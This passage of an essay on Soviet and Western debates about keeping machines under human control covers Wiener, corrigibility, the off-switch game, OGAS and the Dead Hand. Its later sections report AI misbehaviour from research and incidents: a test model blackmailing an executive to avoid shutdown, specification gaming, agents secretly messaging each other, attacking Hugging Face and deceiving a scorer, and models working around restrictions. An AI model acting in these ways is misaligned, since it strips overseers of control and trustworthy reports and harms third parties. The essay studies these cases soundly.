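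Kolmogorov was answering a fear of losing dignity. His phrase could perhaps also cover a fear of the automata themselves, but he doesn't discuss losing control of them in this part of the lecture. He knew of that fear, since he had earlier recommended Lem's story "Friend", about a machine that wants to control humanity, as interesting and witty. He then immediately complained that science fiction writers lacked imagination about what intelligent beings would look like. Yefremov, for example, believed that all perfect things resemble each other, so any highly organized being would have two eyes and a nose.

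This reply answers the worry about dignity well. Someone who learns how a violin produces its sound can enjoy a concert as much as before, and the same may be true of learning how a composer's brain works. Pride in building the machines is less evenly shared. A translator whose work a machine now does faster did not build it, and may not feel much better because the engineers who did are also human.

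Pride in a machine also does nothing to keep it under control. Any pride the rabbi in the legend felt in his golem would not have stopped the water from rising.

### Aims that nobody sets

Berg had defined control by goals that somebody has already given to the controlling organ. Kolmogorov thought this was too narrow for cybernetics, which should also explain how systems with aims arise where there were none before. In his account, acting "rationally" (the translation's word for what was presumably *tselesoobrazno*, which is closer to "purposefully") usually includes being able to protect oneself from harm or help oneself reproduce. He asked whether a crystal that grows from a seed acts this way, and called it an intermediate form.

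He then asked who sets the purpose of heredity, which passes on an organism's structure while leaving room for change. He suggested that the system, viewed as a whole, sets its own aim of developing by weeding out unsuitable copies and multiplying better ones. He added that anyone who imitates life with automata has to consider that aims change during evolution.

Kolmogorov did not work through what this would mean for machines. Suppose engineers who want ore build mining robots that copy themselves with small random differences. A robot that keeps some of the metal to build extra copies will leave more descendants than one that hands it all over, and so will a robot that avoids the workshop where engineers dismantle old models. After many generations, most of the robots might do both, even though nobody programmed them to and none of them is hostile to people.

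The engineers could prevent this by choosing which robots get copied, as dog breeders do. But then the robots would not be evolving on their own, which was the possibility that interested Kolmogorov. Dorodnitsyn's plan to build in loyalty from the beginning has the same difficulty, because among machines that copy themselves freely, loyalty would last only as long as the loyal machines left at least as many copies as the others.

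Kolmogorov left among his papers an outline for a book or long article on the foundations of cybernetics. It lists several ways in which systems improve, including variation and selection, learning by trial, and self-programming. The last entry puts "artificial living beings" beside the words "social contract", in quotation marks. He may only have been listing examples of complex systems that people design, rather than suggesting an agreement between people and such beings.

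Kolmogorov's position in the lecture differs greatly from the one in his encyclopedia article, where he wrote that machines only assist with human purposes. He may have changed his mind, since Tondl mentions that he had once held sceptical views about cybernetics. Readers who had found the article reassuring could no longer rely on it for the machines of the future, and the pride he offered in the lecture was no substitute for that reassurance.

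### An observer without sympathy

The British mathematician Alan Turing had asked whether people could build a machine that nobody could distinguish from a human being. Kolmogorov was more interested in whether they could create new life that was as highly organized as ours but perhaps completely different. He admitted that such beings might be hard to understand. Anyone who watches a cat or a dog closely can tell what it wants without knowing any science, but birds and fish are harder to understand. He wondered whether people could find out at all if a thinking mould had ideals of beauty.

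He also imagined the reverse case, a bystander who watches human society as we watch an ant hill, with no sympathy for people and no ability to understand what they think or suffer. This bystander would soon work out what a railway timetable does, because people who lose theirs miss their trains. But he would be baffled when, in the evening, a crowd gathers in a large space, a few people climb onto a platform and move about in a disorderly way, and the rest sit quietly and then go home.

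Kolmogorov introduced the bystander to show that science needs a language for describing any organized system from the outside. He did not ask what would happen if the bystander could also rearrange the ant hill. The bystander might well improve the trains and close the theatres without meaning any harm. Kolmogorov's artificial beings could be in the same position, and he gave no reason to expect more sympathy from them than from the bystander.

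Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky answered the lecture in early 1962, in the youth magazine that had printed it. They argued that automata would become less like people as they improved. Tondl found this partly persuasive, and observed that it would have been absurd to give the motor car four legs because it replaced the horse. He added that a model with more functions needs more parts, and that these give it properties the living original never had. The two engineers meant their argument to restrain Kolmogorov's optimism about imitating life. But it also gives people more reason to worry about control, because the machines would become harder to understand as they became more capable.

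Tondl thought the two sides were partly discussing different things. Kolmogorov focused on what a machine can do, and the engineers on what it is made of and how it works. Tondl saw no fixed limit to what machines might do, and expected them to acquire some abilities that exist nowhere in nature or society. But his survey covers only abilities, and he did not ask whether people could stop a machine that had them.

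He argued that people always live and work with tools, so it makes no sense to consider their abilities separately from those of their technology. On this view, whatever a cybernetic machine can do is something that people can do, and every advance in machines is an advance for people too. If he was right, a machine's strength is humanity's own, so nobody needs to fear a machine stronger than humanity.

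A crane's strength belongs to its builder in any useful sense only as long as the crane lifts what the builder wants lifted. If it swings out of control, a stronger crane does more damage. Tondl's argument applies to machines that people already control, so it cannot show that people will keep control of them. Fiałkowski and Lem were less confident that all would go smoothly.

### Successors who want something else

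Someone could accept that machines will one day replace humanity and still see nothing to fear, much as parents are often glad when their children go further than they did. Kolmogorov's satisfaction in creating "complex and wonderful things" would be a natural starting point for this view, though he did not say that people should feel this way about being replaced.

Most parents would be less glad if their child cared about nothing they had ever cared about. Kolmogorov's question about ideals of beauty therefore matters more for our successors than for a mould on another planet. Beings that could solve any equation but saw no point in music, friendship or the theatre would be an impressive achievement, and their taking over could still be a terrible loss. They might have values of their own that people are too limited to appreciate, but that possibility is a weak reason to stay calm about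 a change that people might be unable to reverse.

The American historian Steven Dick later proposed in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that this kind of succession may already have happened elsewhere. He suggested that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where intelligence has moved from flesh and blood to AI through cultural rather than biological evolution. If he is right, humanity's replacement by machines might be a normal stage in the history of intelligent life. That would make it less surprising, but people would still have reasons to avoid it, as they do with death, which is also normal.

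The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky helped organize scientific conferences on contact with other civilizations, including a Soviet-American one in Armenia in 1971. НГ-Наука (2021), a Russian newspaper's science supplement, reports that he later gave up what he called "adolescent optimism" about finding them, and discusses this change of mind together with the hypothesis that life on Earth is unique. If life on Earth is unique, people have more reason to care what their successors want, because nobody else would be left to value the things they didn't value.

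## Does setting a machine's goals keep it under control?

Kolmogorov's artificial beings might come to want things people do not, because nobody would have set their aims. Kol'man, Berg and Glushkov did not expect this of a machine whose goals people had set. Norbert Wiener thought such a machine could also escape human control, and explained why in *Science* in May 1960, a month before he visited Moscow.

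### Wiener's bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers because they could step in at any time and change what it was doing. Berg and colleagues took much the same position in their preface eight years later.

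Wiener's evidence that machines could be original came from checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, then makes the move with the highest total. Anyone who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again. A learning program periodically reviews earlier games and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

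That was an exaggeration, since a programmer who loses to a computer at checkers can still unplug it. Wiener's argument about time was better. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might need longer to understand it than the machine needed to act. They could then be too late to prevent harm, even if their controls worked perfectly.

Soviet authors had explained control in terms of feedback, and Wiener pointed out that human supervision is also a form of feedback. He compared a slow supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because the muscles send back no information about their position. Similarly, a supervisor with the off switch within reach may not know that it is time to use it.

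Wiener worried most about nuclear war. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, explains that an American president had two or three hours to recall bombers, but only a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, which could not be recalled. Wiener expected that learning machines might soon help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

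His other example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody would buy before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory follows its owner's instructions exactly and has no will of its own. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

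Wiener also made a weaker argument in the article, comparing machines to slaves. He wrote that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that nobody can be completely both. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. But the Greek had his own wishes before he was enslaved, and Dorodnitsyn would have replied that a machine need not have any wishes except those its builders give it. Wiener's comparison works better as a point about judgement. A master who asks a clever slave to run the household must let him decide how, and may not be able to tell whether he decided well.

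### Samuel's answer

In September 1960, *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener described. In the main passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that it puts out only what has been put in, apart from occasional malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

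Kol'man could have given the same reply as Samuel, that people set a machine's goals. Samuel worked for one of the largest corporations in America, so the argument cannot have been peculiar to socialism. It may have appealed to anybody who had computers to promote to a nervous public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper story with a headline about IBM experts saying that electronic brains were no threat to man's world.

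Samuel's own checkers program makes his answer look weaker. According to the abstract of his paper on it, the program needed only 8 or 10 hours to learn to play better than he did. It started with the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without being told how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. Samuel had put in the sense of direction and the method of learning, but not the skill that beat him, because he did not have it. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true only if "put in" covers everything that follows from the program, including what the programmer could not have foreseen.

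Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Kolmogorov would not have accepted this choice, since he thought a person was a material system and saw nothing degrading in that. Wiener's argument required neither belief. In his example, the bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out the owner's intention "as specified in advance", to use Samuel's phrase.

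Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he still held this view some twenty years later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's late worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and wrote that they had turned out to be largely unjustified. That was a reasonable reading of the record up to 1981. But Samuel also remarked that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 partly because he wrongly expected them to remain very limited. The record Samuel relied on also came from limited machines, few of which could do much without a person at hand.

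### Docile enough

Wiener's examples were machines that play checkers and make bottles. In a 1965 article, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

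Berg and colleagues had also considered machines that build improved versions of themselves, and were sure that human purposes would carry over because people had designed the first one. Good treated this as a condition that might not hold. He gave no argument that it would fail, but his wording makes control depend heavily on the first machine, because people would be asking that machine how to control it. If it was not already docile, they would have little reason to trust its answer. They might not be able to check it either, since the machine would be better than they were at this kind of work.

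Dorodnitsyn's plan fits Good's condition better than the preface does. He wanted builders to build loyalty into machines from the beginning, which is when Good's machine would need it. Dorodnitsyn and Good differed in how confident they were that somebody would succeed.

### Subsidiary intentions

Samuel assumed that a machine's subsidiary intentions would be harmless because they came from the programmer's intentions. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that some would not be harmless. A machine can usually do more towards its goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has plenty of money, electricity and computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called such aims instrumental goals, because they are useful for reaching almost any other goal. A sufficiently capable machine might pursue them even though nobody had mentioned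 them.

This is a problem for Kol'man's claim that a machine has only the purposes people give it, and for Andryushchenko's claim that it has no needs. Both men may have been right about where a machine's first goal comes from, and Andryushchenko was right that an idle computer lasts a long time. But a computer with a job can't do it while idle, so the job gives it a reason to keep running.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from a test that the AI company Anthropic uses. In a fictional scenario, a language model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. One model reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", meaning to serve American interests, and decided to use the affair against Kyle.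 People had given the model its goal, but nobody had told it to stay switched on.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model in this example took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. When they gave the AI in one of the scenarios a name other than Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, it misbehaved considerably more often. So the model may have been imitating a scheming computer from science fiction instead of working out for itself that it needed to survive, though the consequences for Kyle would be the same.

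The general argument has limits too, because a machine's reason to stay switched on can be weak. A machine whose job takes ten minutes has little to gain from resisting a shutdown next week. Designers can also try to give a machine other goals that outweigh its reasons to resist.

### The boat and the coin

Wiener's bottle factory has a modern equivalent. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the program to score as many points as it could, assuming that this would make it finish the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per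 cent more than human players.

Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose. Berg had defined control as processing information according to given goals, and by that definition the boat was under perfect control. He also wrote that people who want to control a complex process have to know its final goal. The researchers knew their goal but wrote down a slightly different one. Glushkov's planners could have made the same mistake. Their program would have run the railway through a village cemetery if that was the cheapest route and nobody had programmed it to avoid cemeteries, though somebody would probably have noticed the error on the map.

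A machine can also go wrong when its designers reward exactly the right thing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with *CoinRun*, a game in which a figure has to reach a coin. They trained a program to play it with the coin always at the far right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the program still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned to head for the end.

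This is goal misgeneralization, and it is a particular problem for Dorodnitsyn. He defined a machine's will as a specific goal in its program, as though a designer could write the goal down and be sure it was there. But nobody wrote a goal into the *CoinRun* program. The researchers rewarded it for reaching the coin, and training adjusted millions of numbers until it did well. They could not tell from those numbers which goal it had acquired, and found out by moving the coin. The toy mouse that Kol'man described in the 1950s might have failed the same test. If it had stored only a route, and somebody had moved the bacon after the first run, it would have gone to an empty cell.

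Kashtanka had the opposite problem. She stayed attached to the joiner even at the circus, when an attachment to someone kinder might have served her better. It is hard to know in advance what an animal or a program has become attached to, and designers who want a loyal machine have to get its attachments right even for situations they have not thought of.

### A dog that can be called off

One response is to expect mistakes and build a machine that people can correct. In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues used the word "corrigibility" to mean that a system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. This differs from the loyalty Dorodnitsyn wanted. A loyal guard dog attacks a man climbing through the window, but it is corrigible only if it stops when its owner explains that the man is her brother and has lost his key.

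A machine's loyalty to its masters can even make it harder to correct. Suppose Dorodnitsyn's builders want to change the goal of a machine that protects its masters by locking them indoors. If the machine judges this plan by its present goal, it will expect the change to cause more accidents, so it will have a reason to prevent the change. Dorodnitsyn considered a fixed purpose a safeguard because nobody could turn the machine against its masters, but it might also keep the masters from correcting a mistake.

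In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot in their model is trying to do what a person values, but it is not certain what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for the person to approve the plan or switch the robot off.

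Suppose a household robot is about to throw away an old box of papers. It estimates a 0.6 probability that its owner would be glad, which it values at +10, and a 0.4 probability that the box contains letters she treasures, whose loss it values at −20. Throwing the box away is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and the owner knows what is in the box, she will say yes in the good case and stop it in the bad one. Leaving the decision to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, more than either alternative.

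On average, asking a well-informed owner never does worse than acting without asking or switching off. If U is the action's value to her, asking gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Acting gives it U even when U is negative, and switching off always gives 0. In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The advantage disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the owner would be glad, acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring to her. And real owners make mistakes. Here is the same decision for robots with different degrees of confidence, with a last column for an owner who gives the wrong answer one time in five:

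| Robot's confidence that the owner would be glad | Throw the box away | Switch off | Ask an owner who is never wrong | Ask an owner who is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is 60 per cent sure should ask either owner, but one that is 95 per cent sure should ask only the owner who never makes mistakes and overrule the other owner. This is a problem when the robot's confidence is unjustified, because a robot that is certain and wrong throws the letters away without asking.

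Dorodnitsyn's machine belongs near the bottom of the table. Its builders have fixed its main purpose, so it has no doubt about what it is for. It might still ask its masters about facts, but Dorodnitsyn expected its brain to be better than theirs, so it would often conclude that they were mistaken.

The game still requires someone to give the machine the right goal. It assumes a robot that already cares about what its owner values and is unsure exactly what that is, and someone would have to build or train that attitude into it. A robot that watched its owner for years might also become confident enough to stop asking. Still, this approach lets a designer switch the machine on without first listing everything people care about, an advantage that neither Wiener nor Dorodnitsyn could offer.

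### Training the reasons

Dorodnitsyn's central claim was that builders could make a machine loyal. Anthropic's researchers have tried something close to this and reported the results. Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's older models, into fictional situations in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

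They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, closely resembling the tests, in which an AI had the chance to do something wrong and did not take it. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the AI also thought about its values and explained why it was refusing. These lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1 per cent.

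The most surprising result came from examples unlike the tests, in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on these worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

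This supports Dorodnitsyn's view, because builders can change what a machine is disposed to do, and the change can carry over to situations that were not in the training. He had also said that engineers should give a machine a main purpose and let it find the right actions, instead of listing them one by one. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they compared teaching reasons with teaching conduct. Training on fiction about AIs that behave well also made the model behave better, although the stories were not about blackmail.

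Their results also show how easily builders could be fooled. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Anybody who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the model was loyal. The researchers also noticed that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. It had apparently learned what Claude was supposed to think without fully applying this to itself.

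Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out other situations in which it would do harm. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. Anthropic had used their methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards and had seen improvements, but the researchers had no systematic evidence that the methods would keep working as models became more capable. They also did not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

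### What the agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running programs as it goes. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, later examined what went wrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

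The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to get a pass from the automatic scorer anyway. They carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They didn't need it to cheat, because within hours they had worked out which answers the scorer would accept, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got them.

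Much of this looks like the boat in the lagoon on a larger scale. People had set the goal, and the agents pursued it in a way nobody at OpenAI had wanted. Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so confusion about their instructions doesn't fully explain their behavior. Pursuing a high score for themselves doesn't explain everything they did either, because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which nobody had asked them to do.

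In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to deceive the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators had only six days at OpenAI. Most of the very long transcripts were read by AI programs, which the investigators described as often unreliable. They also judged the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may be incomplete.

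Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Here the people who set the goal were wrong about the machine's surroundings. The Soviet reply does not account for such mistakes, but a goal that is harmless in an isolated test environment may be dangerous in one connected to the internet.

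Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases it worked around restrictions to reach data or get past a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases it identified did very little damage.

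In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew a distinction that Dorodnitsyn might have appreciated. The company did not believe that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own, but had seen it willing to do things it should not in order to finish difficult tasks. Similarly, an employee devoted to an employer might still forge a signature to get the accounts in on time.

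Other evidence fits Dorodnitsyn's view less well. A later article on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents case studies in which a model went against its user's instructions for reasons of its own, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. Such case studies cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that excessive zeal for the user's task cannot be the whole explanation. They are also hard to reconcile with Samuel's view that any intention a machine seemed to have must be the programmer's or follow from it.

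Dorodnitsyn expected large collectives to keep machines safe because their members would never agree to do something disastrous. OpenAI's staff never agreed to attack Hugging Face. They set a test, and the agents pursued it in a way nobody had approved. The collective did help afterwards, when OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts and Anthropic told the agencies whose websites were involved. This kind of inquiry is useful as long as the damage is small enough to repair and people can still switch the machines off.

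## Does a planned society keep machines under control?

OpenAI and Anthropic are competing private companies, so Kol'man could have blamed capitalism for what their models did. He expected people to have little to fear from machines once everyone owned them in common. The Soviet state did own its computers, and from 1962 Viktor Glushkov tried to persuade the country's leaders to use them to manage the whole economy.

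### Glushkov's network

According to Glushkov, Aleksei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told him in November 1962 to design a computerized system for managing the economy. Glushkov headed a commission for which he could walk into any minister's office to ask questions or watch the minister make decisions. In 1963 he visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. He gave this account to his daughter in January 1982, in the last weeks of his life, and Malinovsky prints it in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*.

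The plan, later called OGAS, had three levels. According to New East Digital Archive, some 20,000 computers at important production sites would send data to hundreds of regional centres, which would pass it on to a central processor. Malinovsky puts the number of local centres at 10,000. Users could access the data from anywhere on the network after an automatic identity check, and the data would feed mathematical models that helped manage the economy. Glushkov also wanted electronic money, but dropped the idea when Keldysh, the president of the Academy, warned that it would only stir up controversy.

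Suppose a tractor factory runs out of bearings while a plant in another ministry has thousands in its warehouse. Without the network, the plant's manager could keep quiet about them in case he needed them later. With it, a planner could look up the stock, and a model could calculate where the bearings would be most useful.

Glushkov described how information would move in much more detail than how authority would be divided. He wanted a new state committee, backed by ten to fifteen research institutes, to modernize government administration. Ministers would presumably have kept their posts but lost the advantage of knowing things that nobody else could check. He put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and expected a return of at least 100 billion. He told Kosygin that the job would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

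### Music for hens

Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Department, objected that his department owed its existence to Lenin and was doing its job well. The commission cut the economic part of the plan. Officials burned that part because it was top secret, and did not let Glushkov's institute keep a copy. In 1964 the government gave the rest of the project to Starovsky's department to rework. The department spent two years counting documents in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, two of the places farthest from Moscow, and produced a design that the next commission rejected. The state planning agency then took over and had achieved nothing by 1968.

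News that the Americans were building ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, revived the project. The Politburo, the Party's top committee, discussed it in the autumn of 1970, when both Brezhnev and Kosygin were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said egg production had risen considerably, and that the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering a national system. The Politburo approved a network of computing centres without the economic models, and reduced Glushkov's committee to a department of an existing committee.

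Glushkov learned two years later that Garbuzov had also spoken to Kosygin. Garbuzov had warned that the Party's Central Committee would use the new committee to monitor Kosygin's economic decisions, and Kosygin had turned against the new committee. The episode is a strong example of Ilyenkov's view that problems between people and machines are really problems between people.

Factory managers had similar worries. A CIA report on Soviet industrial computing suggests that senior managers might fear losing control if computing power spread too widely, while junior managers might fear that computing would strengthen the centre. Closely linked systems also left little room for "error or obfuscation", which managers had often needed.

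Glushkov's version is one-sided. He blamed economists, ministers and even a CIA disinformation campaign. Malinovsky, who had worked with him, plainly admired him. But his opponents had some good reasons. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) reports that Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968. The Moscow institute developing a national system of economic management received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Its first "network" consisted of two machines. Malinovsky himself thought the plan had come too early.

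### What the ministries built

Each ministry instead built its own system, on the assumption that someone would connect them later. In Nautilus, the historian Slava Gerovitch describes these systems as incompatible and largely useless. The ministries did not want to share information or power and used their computers to protect both.

An attempt to impose a standard also had little success. Glushkov, in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recalled orders that 600 systems in nine ministries should follow a design from a radio plant in Kuntsevo. Most ministries just renamed their existing systems "Kuntsevo". Only the Ministry of Machine Building used the design widely, because it had started later and had little of its own in place.

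About 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s, according to Gerovitch, there were about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen, and a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Many of the figures in these documents were wrong because junior officials wanted to look successful. Kol'man had asked for information to flow both ways with as little distortion as possible, but computers could not remove officials' reasons for distorting it.

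### A safeguard nobody tried

In one sense the ministries kept their machines under control. They made sure that the computers could do little, and they never gave up a decision to a national computer system.

The behavior of the Soviet ministries weakens Kol'man's reply, which assumed that people who own things in common will want the same things. The ministries all had the same owner, yet they hid information from each other as rival firms would. The Americans cooperated better, and Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, attributes ARPANET to collaboration and well-managed state subsidies. Neither much resembles the capitalism that Kol'man described.

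A defender of Kol'man could fairly answer that Soviet voters could not dismiss a minister who hoarded bearings, and that Kol'man had based his model society on books that praised the power to dismiss such officials. The Soviet Union therefore did not test the society he had in mind, but it also follows that state ownership alone is not the safeguard.

OGAS was never finished, so its failure doesn't show whether it would have stayed under control. Glushkov was confident that it would have. According to a CIA report on Soviet AI research (1964), he argued at the Moscow conference of June 1962 that a machine could be smarter than one person, or even a group, but never smarter than human society as a whole. But a whole society can't check a plan itself. It has to rely on a group, such as the staff of a planning agency, and Glushkov had conceded that a machine could be smarter than a group.

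His experience as a manager supports this. He ran his institute by giving his deputies responsibility and refusing to overrule them on details. He found that this worked with two levels of management but much less well with three or more, because his deputies wouldn't delegate anything themselves. OGAS would have had three levels of computing centres, with ministries on top.

### The Dead Hand

The Soviet armed forces had better computers than the planners and fewer doubts about using them. Their engineers designed a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to strike back after an American nuclear attack had killed the Soviet leaders. It would fire command missiles, which would broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles that had survived.

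Burr and Savranskaya explain in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) that people could launch the command missiles by hand. Engineers also worked on an automatic trigger with sensors to detect the light, tremors or radiation from a nuclear strike.

Witnesses disagree about what happened to the trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet side had judged such systems too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them. Several others said that the armed forces had deployed the trigger but would switch it on only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, gave the most detailed account in a 1993 interview, which *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarizes from notes. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, and that the director of his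 institute and the Party secretary for military industry had approved it. By his account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on another general's advice, and it "was never realized".

Surikov was well placed to know what had happened to his own design, but he might not have known about a later one. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes a system that entered service in 1985 with three officers present. If Surikov was right, the social order did not keep people in charge of the final decision. The Party's secretary had agreed to leave it to sensors, and two soldiers objected.

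Perimeter might have given Soviet leaders more time to decide whether to launch their missiles, even though it handed a machine the decision to retaliate after their death. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two Russian sources who said that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who sees signs of an attack and expects to lose his missiles within minutes has a strong reason to fire at once, even if the signs may be false. If he knows that the country can strike back after his death, he can wait to find out whether the attack is real.

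Public ownership did not stop the arms industry from pushing weapons on its customers either. Burr and Savranskaya report that it used its influence to deliver more weapons than the armed services had asked for. Design bureaus competed to build different missiles for the same job. Industry officials objected to proposals to cut the number of missiles, saying this would cause unemployment. Kol'man had thought capitalists wanted weapons for the profits, but these officials behaved in much the same way without having shareholders.

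The Americans faced the same pressure to act quickly. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), called firing on warning "the best military answer" to a possible submarine attack on the command's missile sites. A critic in the Carter administration later objected that a president could decide in a few minutes to retaliate but should not have to. An enemy with fast missiles was enough to put either government in this position, whatever its economic system.

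### Sunlight on the clouds

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow. He could not launch anything himself, but his superiors were waiting for his report and would have had only minutes to act on it.

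The false alarm came at a bad time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports that since 1981 the KGB's "main objective" had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rising missiles. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook.

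Nobody wanted the false alarm or stood to profit from it. The state owned the satellites, employed the engineers and wanted only true warnings. The fault was technical, and it would have been just as dangerous in an American system. But it could start a war only because two hostile states had missiles ready to fire.

The incident also makes Kol'man's hopes about collective discipline look less attractive. Petrov thought it was lucky that he was on duty, because he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders.

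### Two firms and one owner

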